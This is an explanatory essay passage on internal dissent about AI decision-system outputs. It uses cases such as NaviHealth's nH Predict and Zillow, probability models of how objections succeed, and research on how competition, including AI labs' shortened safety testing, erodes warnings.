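# Competitive pressure and internal dissent about AI system outputs

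## What it means to challenge an AI system inside a firm

Many firms now use machine-learning software to make, or advise on, decisions that people used to make by themselves, such as whether an insurer pays a claim, what price a customer sees, how long a patient stays in a nursing home, or whether a product is ready to ship. Employees who work with the software sometimes see that it is wrong. Some of them object, and some objections lead to changes. Much of the research on why objections succeed or fail comes from other settings, such as aircraft carriers, the space program, hospitals and ordinary offices. Checking the software's work takes time and money, and competition gives firms a reason to save both.

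### The system, its builder and its user

An AI decision system is software that uses a learned model to make or recommend decisions in a firm's work. Its output can be a score, a recommendation, a decision or, for a chatbot, its behavior toward users.

One well-documented example is nH Predict, an algorithm from NaviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for American health insurers. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and generates a target discharge date. In *Finalist*, a collection of their investigations for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described what happened when NaviHealth's own clinical staff disagreed with those dates.

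An AI system's recommendation can be almost as hard for employees to depart from as a decision. NaviHealth calls the nH Predict algorithm a guide and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. But internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that case managers had a 2023 target of keeping patients' total days within 1% of the algorithm's projection, down from 3% the year before. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the target allowed them up to 101. UnitedHealth Group, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, says the target was one of several performance measures and that it is false that it gives employees incentives to deny care with the tool. Patients and the estates of patients sued in 2023, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) shows that the two sides were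 still in dispute over documents in February 2026.

The firm that builds an AI system is often not the firm that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the EU AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as a firm that develops a system (or pays someone else to) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority. One company can be both, since the Act also covers systems that a firm builds for its own use. The roles can be hard to separate, as at NaviHealth, which built the algorithm and whose case managers run it on behalf of a sister company, UnitedHealthcare, and UnitedHealthcare's competitor Humana.

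When a firm buys an AI system from another company, the people who see its errors may not be the people who can fix them. An insurer's reviewers, for example, see the bad results but rely on the supplier's engineers, who may never see a claimant's file, to retrain the model. A complaint about a whole class of errors then has to go from the insurer to the supplier, and either company may regard the problem as the other's.

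In insurance, at least, a firm keeps its legal duties when it buys an AI system from a supplier. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin to every insurer in the state, holds insurers to the same standards whatever tools they use. Under the bulletin, insurers should also consider contract terms that let them audit outside suppliers, but only "where appropriate and available". An insurer without audit rights is still responsible for decisions it may be unable to examine.

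### Forms of dissent

Dissent is any act by which someone inside the firm disputes an AI system's output or the decision to rely on the system. These forms of dissent need different remedies, and managers who confuse them tend to offer the wrong remedy.

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation in a single case. A reviewer might, for example, give a patient another week of care without changing the model. Many reviewers do not have this power. NaviHealth's case managers could only request an override by recommending more days, and a physician reviewer made the final decision.

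A pattern objection is a claim that the system is wrong in a whole class of cases. In 2021 NaviHealth employees in at least two states noticed that the company was cutting off payment for patients who still needed daily intravenous antibiotics. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, so the employees thought these cases were unusually clear. Another override would have helped only one patient. Fixing the pattern required changing the model or the rules for using it, and the two are easy to confuse. Several of the former employees who spoke to Ross and Herman thought the algorithm was useful but objected that managers treated its predicted discharge date as a target, which retraining the model would not have fixed.

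Someone who objects to a release argues, before that release causes harm, that a system is not ready to launch or to restart after a failure. Such objections work best where the firm has a release gate, where a named person or group must approve the system before it goes live. They often come from technical staff, who may have less standing than their job titles suggest. At a workshop on AI risk recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the Stanford researcher Melissa Valentine described a group of data scientists who had less authority than others on their project and had to compromise on analytical practices they thought important.

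Refusal means declining to carry out the decision, as when a reviewer will not sign the denial. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from poor performance. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a NaviHealth case manager, told Ross and Herman that meeting the numbers meant disregarding what patients needed. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals. She said these included the length-of-stay target as well as paperwork deadlines, and that she missed the deadlines because of her caseload. A personnel file would probably record all of this as underperformance rather than dissent.

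Employees who resign express their disagreement, but the firm also loses people who know about the error. Employees who go to a regulator, a court or a journalist involve someone the firm's managers do not control. The former NaviHealth employees disclosed what they knew, most of them anonymously because they feared retaliation, and the federal agency that runs Medicare then told STAT it was looking into the allegations.

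Banks use the term "effective challenge" for critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and standing to get it changed. NaviHealth's case managers were licensed clinicians, so they had the competence but lacked independence, standing or both.

### Three bodies of research

High-reliability organizations run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, traces research on them to a group at Berkeley in the mid-1980s that studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Roberts concedes that researchers in the field still disagree about the definition and mostly study organizations they already believe to be reliable. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, where he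 argued that in high-risk uses the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organization.

Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes circumstances classed as "not okay" slowly becoming "okay". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

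Researchers who study employee voice examine when people raise a concern at work and when they stay silent. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, trace much of this research to the economist Albert Hirschman, who described voice, exit and loyalty as responses to a bad state of affairs. A central idea is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up.

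In this literature, "voice" is narrower than dissent. *Investigating voice in action teams* uses the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison's definition, which requires the employee to speak to "persons who might be able to take appropriate action". Complaining to a colleague who can't act on the problem therefore doesn't count as voice, even if the complaint is accurate. The review also treats whistleblowing as separate from voice.

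*Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, distinguishes silence, which means knowingly withholding a concern, from saying little, which may only mean having nothing to say. A manager who hears no complaints about an AI system cannot tell whether employees are withholding concerns or have none.

### The four links

For an objection to correct an error, four things have to happen in order. Someone notices the error. That person says so. The objection reaches somebody with the power to act on it. The outcome changes. Each step has a probability, given that the steps before it have happened, and the share of errors that the firm corrects is the product:

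share corrected = P(noticed) × P(voiced, if noticed) × P(reaches power, if voiced) × P(outcome changes, if it reaches power)

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities, and it does not require the steps to be independent. It is useful because four probabilities that are each tolerable can have a very small product.

A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the system gets 500 of them wrong. Forty reviewers check about 250 claims each and need a manager's approval to change a decision. If reviewers have a 40% chance of noticing each error, they notice 200. If each later step has a 50% chance of happening, they object to 100 of those errors, 50 objections reach a manager who can approve a change, and 25 decisions are changed. The insurer corrects 5% of its errors and sends 475 wrong decisions to customers.

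To a manager, 50 sound objections out of 10,000 claims would suggest that the system is wrong about 0.5% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. If the firm tracks approved overrides instead, the apparent error rate falls to 0.25%. A low override rate could therefore reflect either an accurate system or a broken process for challenging its outputs.

Because the links multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result.

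| Change at the invented insurer | Errors corrected, of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 25 |
| Any one link doubled | 50 |
| Noticing and speaking both doubled | 100 |
| Noticing perfect, the other links at 0.5 | about 63 |
| The other links perfect, noticing at 0.4 | 200 |

Even if reviewers were trained to catch every error, the insurer would still correct only one in eight. With a perfectly open culture and perfectly responsive managers, 300 errors would still go uncorrected because nobody noticed them. The share of errors that reviewers notice is also the figure most likely to fall without anyone deciding that it should. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard worried that humans will watch AI less closely as it gets more accurate.

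The table treats the links as independent, but in real firms they affect one another. Former NaviHealth case managers said that the company denied most of their requests for extensions, and that some of their colleagues hardly dared to ask. Where managers rarely change an outcome, reviewers learn to stop objecting. So a change in the last link alone, for better or worse, may have a larger effect than the table's arithmetic suggests.

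Some organizations let the person who notices a problem act on it without approval. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of flight operations on US Navy carriers, reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flights without first asking a superior. If the invented insurer let reviewers change results themselves, it would correct 100 errors a month instead of 25.

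The manager's approval can still be useful, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they wrongly dispute 1% of the 9,500 correct results. That adds 95 bad objections to the 100 good ones, so without an approval step the insurer would fix 100 errors and create 95 new ones. Approval is worth having if managers can tell good objections from bad. If they reject a fixed share without looking closely, the insurer creates fewer new errors but also fixes fewer existing ones.

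The NaviHealth antibiotics complaint may have gone no further than a supervisor. Employees noticed the denials and put their concerns in writing. The supervisor told them that the physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and that a process this large would inevitably produce some poor decisions. A senior clinical manager later told Ross and Herman that the company had not been aware of the complaints. If that is right, the objection never reached anyone who could act on the pattern. The account relies on internal messages and former employees, so it cannot show how often this happened.

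Concerns can also reach the right person without being acted on. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses the term "deaf effect" for calls for change that nobody hears or acts on. According to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, inquiries into failures of care repeatedly find that staff had often raised the problem, but nobody acted until it became a disaster.

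There are counts for a roughly similar sequence in American hospitals, though they concern injuries to patients, not AI. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department examined how hospitals had responded to harm events that its own reviewers had identified. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the counts. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events in their reporting and surveillance systems. The inspector general had enough information to follow 48 of those 94. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to some improvement in safety.

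Multiplying through gives about 8%, if the 48 were typical of the 94. For another 16% of the events, investigators could not tell whether the hospital had captured them; counting all of those as captured raises the figure to about 12%. The invented insurer's 5% is therefore not absurdly pessimistic. The most common reason for a missed event, accounting for 46% of them, was that staff had not considered what happened to be harm. Somebody may well have seen the event and thought it was normal.

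### When one voice is enough

Overrides need a separate objection for every error. A pattern objection needs only one, in principle, since a single person who persuades the firm that the system mishandles a whole class of claims can get all of them fixed. So the figure to look at is the chance that at least one person speaks. If each of n people speaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1−p)^n, and the chance that at least one speaks is

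1 − (1−p)^n

Suppose each reviewer at the invented insurer has a 2% chance in a given month of both spotting a pattern and raising it. The chance that at least one reviewer speaks up is 55% with 40 reviewers and 18% with 10. If the insurer cuts its review staff from 40 to 10 because the system has improved, each remaining reviewer would need to be nearly four times as likely to speak up (7.8% instead of 2%) to keep the overall chance at 55%. The objection must then reach someone with power and lead to a change. If each of those steps has a 50% chance, the monthly chance of a fix is about 14% with 40 reviewers and under 5% with 10.

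Even 55% flatters the firm, because people do not decide to stay silent independently of one another.

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that the more widely employees share a piece of information, the less likely any one of them is to take it to a manager, because each assumes that someone else will. The research included a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company and experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). The effect held after controlling for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would help, so removing fear would not be enough to eliminate it. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues have good relationships with managers, since each person can then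 assume that someone better placed will raise the issue.

The evidence covers individual willingness to speak up, not whether whole groups stayed silent, so we can only guess the size of the loss at any particular firm. Suppose each person's chance of speaking up, p, falls in inverse proportion to the number of people who know about the problem, from 2% with 10 reviewers to 0.5% with 40. The chance that at least one of the 40 speaks up is then about 18%, the same as with 10.

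The other reason is that reviewers in one firm share a manager, a set of targets and a memory of what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that conditions keep everyone silent in nine months out of ten, and in the tenth each reviewer speaks with probability 20%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of hearing from at least one of 40 reviewers in a given month drops from 55% to 10%. With 10 reviewers, it is 9%. For any given average probability, varying it for everybody at once always makes total silence more likely than holding it steady. Adding reviewers therefore helps when each hesitates independently, but does very little when they all hesitate for the same reason.

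Reviewers working separately can also miss a pattern of errors. If 80 of the insurer's 500 monthly errors were of one kind, each reviewer would see about two of them among 250 claims, too few to look like a pattern. The NaviHealth employees could see their pattern partly because they compared cases with one another in writing.

Speaking up can also spread. In an experience-sampling study and an experiment, *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* found that seeing a coworker speak up tended to inspire observers and prompt them to speak up as well. This should help an objection once someone has raised it, since a manager will find five reviewers harder to dismiss than one, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to object first.

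## Working out what competition changes

The invented insurer leaves 475 of its 500 monthly errors uncorrected even before competition is considered. Suppose a rival starts settling claims in two days instead of ten and wins customers as a result. The insurer has to respond, and most of its options are ordinary management decisions, such as employing fewer reviewers, giving each claim less time, setting a daily quota, promising a launch date for the next version of the software, or paying bonuses for speed. Each can weaken a link in the chain from noticing an error to changing the outcome, even though none forbids anyone to object.

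| Link | What a firm may change to keep up | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices | Fewer reviewers, less time per case, shorter tests before launch | Minutes per case; days between the final version and the launch |
| That person says so | Throughput quotas, bonuses for volume | What an objection costs the reviewer in time or pay |
| The objection reaches someone with power | Cuts to the staff who sort and forward objections | Age of unanswered objections |
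| The outcome changes | A launch date fixed in advance, bonuses that depend on it | Whether the firm announced the date before it had test results; share of objections upheld |

The insurer's reviewers each check about 250 claims in 150 working hours a month, or one every 36 minutes. If the insurer halves the staff, each reviewer has 18 minutes a claim. Writing up an objection might take half an hour, so a reviewer on a quota who objects falls almost two claims behind. Suppose changes like these lower every link by ten percentage points, so that noticing falls from 40% to 30% and each of the others from 50% to 40%. The insurer then corrects about 10 errors a month instead of 25.

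It is harder to establish that a rival caused the change, because a firm may also cut reviewers when its owners want higher profits. It helps to check whether the cut followed a rival's move and whether managers gave that as the reason at the time. It also helps to compare parts of the firm. If the insurer cut review time for car insurance, where the rival is active, but not for farm insurance, where it has no rival, competition is a likely cause. If it cut both equally, a general drive to save money is the better explanation.

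### Drift toward the boundary of safe work

Small cuts tend to accumulate. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposes a model of how this happens, based on decades of research into industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm fails financially if it crosses one, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses another, and the third separates safe work from unsafe work. People have a lot of freedom within this space, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. But there is an overall direction, because managers favor cheaper ways of working (Rasmussen's "cost gradient") and workers find easier ones (the "effort gradient"). Both lead away from bankruptcy and overwork, and so toward the boundary of safe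 work.

People often can't tell how close that boundary is. Hazardous operations usually have several layers of protection, so when one layer fails, nothing visible happens. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on what people in other departments have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Managers in one part of the shipping company let too many passengers on board, others put crews under time pressure, and others moved the ship to a port where it needed a different docking procedure. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see the combined effect.

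The same could happen to the invented insurer and its software supplier. The insurer cuts review time because the supplier tests the software, while the supplier shortens its tests because the insurer has reviewers. Either decision might be reasonable if the other firm had not also cut its checks.

Rasmussen blamed "an aggressive, competitive environment" for this drift, and named the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as examples. But Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no commercial rivals. The model depends on pressure to save money or effort, and competition is only one source of that pressure. The model is also based largely on studies of accidents, so we can't use it to estimate how many organizations drift for years without an accident.

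To counter the drift, Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin a firm gives them, and thought that safety campaigns work only while they continue. He also wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and most firms measure speed much better than error. The invented insurer could make the boundary visible by having a separate team recheck a random sample of claims each month and reporting the error rate next to the processing time. A manager who cuts review time would then see both results.

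### When a warning no longer stops a release

Competition can also defeat an objection that everyone has heard and believed. Suppose a firm is about to launch an AI decision system when an engineer warns that it may fail badly, and that a delay would allow the team to fix it. On a purely financial view, the firm should hold the release if

probability of failure × loss from failure > cost of delay

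The firm should hold if the probability of failure is higher than the cost of delay divided by the loss from a failure. If a failure would cost $50 million and a delay would cost $2 million, the threshold is a 4% chance of failure. If a rival is about to launch and the delay would now cost $10 million in lost business, the threshold rises to 20%.

An engineer who puts the risk at 10% therefore stops the release in the first situation but not in the second, even though the expected loss is $5 million both times. Nobody has ignored the engineer, so training managers to listen better would make no difference.

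The thresholds double if the firm bears only half the loss because customers or the public bear the rest.

| | Delay costs $2m | Delay costs $10m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm bears the whole $50m loss | 4% | 20% |
| Firm bears half of it | 8% | 40% |

The calculation assumes that a delay removes the risk completely. If it only reduces the probability of failure from p to q, the firm should delay when (p − q) × loss is greater than the cost of delay. A delay that reduces the risk from 10% to 4% saves $3 million on average, which justifies a delay that costs $2 million but not one that costs $10 million. Managers rarely know these probabilities. If reasonable estimates run from 2% to 25%, the decision depends on which estimate they choose, and a rival's launch gives them a reason to choose a low one.

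The firm's cost of delay can be much higher than the public's. Most of the extra $8 million might be sales lost to the rival, and those customers still get a product. If so, the delay costs society closer to $2 million, and a threshold near 4% would be right for society even though the firm uses 20% or 40%.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams making this kind of choice at once in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

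If none of n competing teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the range of possible capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team risk to zero. If the teams know one another's capabilities, and µ and e are still 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

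These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model has a single prize, whereas in most markets a firm that launches second still has a business. Even within the model, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Still, the model explains why firms that would all prefer to test for longer may not do so.

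Competition can also favor caution, because customers can leave for a competitor after a failure, which makes the loss larger. If a delay costs $10 million, the loss from a failure would have to be $250 million instead of $50 million to bring the threshold back to 4%. Whether customers react that strongly depends partly on whether they can see the failure.

### What customers can see and what they want

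In New York State, licensed private garages and dealers carry out most car emissions tests. The state fixes the price, so they cannot compete by charging less. Many drivers want to pass, and Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that a driver who failed was 11% less likely to return to the same place the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.07 percentage point higher pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, that difference is equivalent to about one in every 100 failures.

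Areas with many testing facilities might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should not matter. Facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. Competition also had no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New businesses, which most need customers, responded more strongly than established ones. The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not observe any cheating, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of these results.

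The inspectors earned hourly wages, so they had little to gain. Earlier research had found that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new workplace, so competition seems to have affected their decisions through the way each business worked. An inspector who wanted to be strict would probably have had to go against colleagues and managers, although the study did not examine dissent.

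A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing a car's stored error codes, but the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, which made cheating harder on the newer cars without removing any competitors. The effect of competition appeared in the older cars, but the stricter rule brought it close to zero in the newer ones.

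Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, studied English hospitals in the 1990s, when hospitals competed mainly on price and there was little public information about quality. Competition shortened waiting times, but deaths after heart attacks were higher where there was more of it. Patients and the health authorities that paid for their care could find out waiting times much more easily than death rates.

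Later reforms gave patients more choice of hospital and, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains, replaced negotiated prices with regulated ones. A hospital could then attract patients only by being better or more convenient. Several studies found that heart attack deaths fell more where hospitals had more rivals. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, retested this using a longer period of data, 2002 to 2010, and more detail about each patient's diagnosis. They found that the 2006 choice reform reduced the death rate among hip fracture patients by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5%. The confidence interval, 0.01 to 1.22, only just excludes zero. They found no statistically significant effect for heart attacks or strokes.

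These studies share a weakness. They measure deaths among emergency patients, who do not choose their hospital, and assume that a hospital that improves to attract other patients also improves for emergency patients. Moscelli and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed. The evidence shows that competition does not always make quality worse, but it is too weak to establish how much competition helps.

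Studies of airlines help separate the effects of competition from those of a shortage of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was clearest for the smaller airlines and absent for the biggest. Deregulation in 1978 exposed airlines to far more competition, but Rose found no rise in accident risk afterward.

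Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, studied American airlines as a whole from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with 8–9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later, or roughly one more every two months. This result is fragile, since it appears only at that lag. Accidents were somewhat less frequent when fewer airlines dominated the market, but that result was not significant at the 5% level. Violations of workplace safety rules also rose with fuel prices, which led Stamolampros to think that managers' decisions were responsible rather than employees' stress.

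According to a summary by BYU (Brigham Young University), Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than their recent performance. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible explanation is that firms cut corners most when a small saving would let them meet their target. If that is right, managers should worry most about an AI system's reviewers when the firm is close to a target, which may not be when competition is fiercest.

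None of this research concerns AI, but a risk manager can use it to ask who can tell when any AI decision system's output is wrong, and whether those people can take their business elsewhere. Users of a navigation app notice wrong directions and can switch apps, so competition should make its developer more receptive to internal warnings. A patient whose insurer wrongly ends payment for a nursing home may not know the decision is wrong, and cannot easily change insurers that week. An error can also please the customer. If a lending model approves a loan the borrower cannot afford, the firm may hear no complaint until much later.

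### AI companies under pressure

Zillow, an American property website, started buying and reselling homes in 2018. It used software to estimate what each home would sell for and based its offers on the estimates. In November 2021 it announced it was closing the business and cutting about 25% of its staff, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in a single quarter. Zillow said future home prices had turned out to be much harder to predict than it had expected.

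Competition has a larger role in press reports and court filings. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had run an effort called Project Ketchup to catch up with its bigger rival, Opendoor, by buying homes faster. Shareholders who sued in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* allege that Zillow raised the prices its software produced and limited how far its own pricing specialists could lower them. A federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in 2022, but that ruling did not establish that the allegations are true. If they are true, Zillow weakened the final check on its prices in order to buy more homes, and the software was only partly to blame for the losses.

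Opendoor faced the same competition and did not close, so competition alone cannot explain what happened. Zillow owned the overpriced homes, and it stopped within months because the losses appeared in its own accounts. A firm whose customers bear the losses can carry on for much longer.

The clearest reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to assess its latest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. Some testers had less than a week before a launch, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the testing, some of whom blamed competitive pressure. The Washington Post had previously reported that OpenAI similarly shortened testing before it released GPT-4o in 2024.

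OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true, and the number of days alone is not enough to judge. But suppose a particular fault takes 30 days of testing to find on average, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day. They have a 99.8% chance of finding it in six months and a 21% chance in a week. For a week to give the same chance as six months, each day of testing would have to be about 26 times as productive. Automated tests may achieve that for faults somebody already knows to look for, but they are less likely to for a fault nobody has thought of, which a person may notice only after using the system for some time.

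The safety policy that OpenAI published in April 2025 also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This amounts to a written version of the release threshold, in which a competitor's actions can change the decision. The conditions make the provision harder to use as an excuse, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

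*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has ethical oversight on paper, but the people responsible for it have little practical effect on decisions. He concluded that competition shortened reviews at all four companies, and that ethics staff could often advise on a launch but not change it. He argued that a mature set of rules did not remove the problem, since Microsoft had one and still faced pressure to release products quickly.

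The study cannot show that competition caused any of this. It relies on one researcher's interpretation of public documents, with no interviews or internal records. Frimpong also chose companies that both faced strong competition and had public disputes over ethics or governance. He didn't compare them with a company under less pressure, so we can't tell whether the disputes would have happened anyway. The evidence for Microsoft is especially thin because, as he acknowledges, conflict there was less visible. His categories are still a useful list of things to look for, such as whether an ethics team has the authority to delay a launch.

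### Warnings lost without market rivals

Three well-known scandals suggest that public bodies with no rivals also lose internal warnings, which would mean that competition isn't necessary for this to happen. Only one of the scandals involved AI.

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The software used simple arithmetic, not AI, to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. The government then demanded repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

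Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal ministers approved the following year did not mention the advice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer on the scheme, later warned senior officials that the system was producing false debts. A royal commission documented these failures in its 2023 report. Officials had no competitor, but the government was counting on the scheme for large budget savings.

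In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received. The authority used a learned model to pick out applications for closer checks, and the Dutch data protection regulator found the model's use of applicants' nationality discriminatory. But officials applying harsh rules caused much of the harm by treating small mistakes as fraud and demanding full repayment. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly toward a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow this advice, and parliament learned of the memo only years later. The memo was about how officials had treated the parents, not about the model, so it was not dissent about an AI output.

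Horizon was a conventional, non-AI accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's state-owned Post Office. From 1999 it sometimes showed false shortfalls in the accounts of people who ran local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on its data. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of known errors. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office on its prosecutions, warned that an important expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office still kept defending the system until it lost a major civil case in 2019.

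Horizon is the least clear-cut of these examples. The Post Office competed with banks and shops for some of its business, the government wanted it to need less subsidy, and Fujitsu had a valuable contract to protect. But branch managers could not choose a different accounting system, so a rival could not attract them by offering a more accurate one.

The release calculation helps explain why such bodies can behave like firms in a race. If an organization bears only 5% of a $50 million loss, its share is $2.5 million, so a delay that costs it $2 million is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss exceeds 80%. Welfare claimants, parents and branch managers bore most of the cost of the errors, and they could not go elsewhere. A monopoly that can pass its losses on may therefore ignore a warning that would stop a firm whose customers can leave.

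These scandals prove that warnings can be lost without competition, but not that competition is harmless, and nobody knows how often public bodies lose warnings compared with private firms. What will help depends on the source of the pressure. If a rival's launch makes delay expensive, one firm can do little about it alone, but a testing rule that binds all the competitors would reduce the penalty for waiting. If the pressure comes from a savings target, the organization can change the target. If other people bear the losses, a regulator or court may have to make the organization pay for them before it gives much weight to warnings from its own staff.

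## Choosing what to copy from high-reliability organizations

An aircraft carrier can launch or land a plane every 48 to 60 seconds, on a crowded deck and within a strict hierarchy. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer on a US government patient safety website, gives carriers as the classic example of an organization that puts safety first under heavy pressure. So pressure doesn't always stop warnings from getting through, and hospitals, power companies and some AI researchers have tried to borrow carriers' practices. But nobody is sure which of those practices keep carriers safe, or which of them would work in an insurance office.

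### What the researchers saw

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began the Berkeley project after a run of disasters that they thought organizations had partly caused, including the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal. They looked for organizations that could easily have had a catastrophe but had not, rather than studying the failures. They chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations felt they faced the same challenges.

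The researchers relied on intensive case studies. Roberts explains that they found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use because a questionnaire works only if its author already knows roughly what to ask.

Their most useful finding about dissent is that authority shifted with the situation. During routine work, decisions followed the chain of command. When the pace rose or something went wrong, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. Senior managers kept watching but stepped in only when they saw a mistake coming. Important information also traveled by several routes at once. Carriers had twenty kinds of communication device, and under a "buddy system" a second crew member watched what the first one did.

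The project had no comparison group of similar organizations with bad records, so it can't show which of these habits made the difference. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about an army gun crew on the eve of World War II. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses. Roberts thinks high-reliability organizations probably keep similar leftover habits, which a firm would also pick up if it copied everything.

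### Five principles in an insurance office

The organizational theorist Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to condense this kind of research into five principles.

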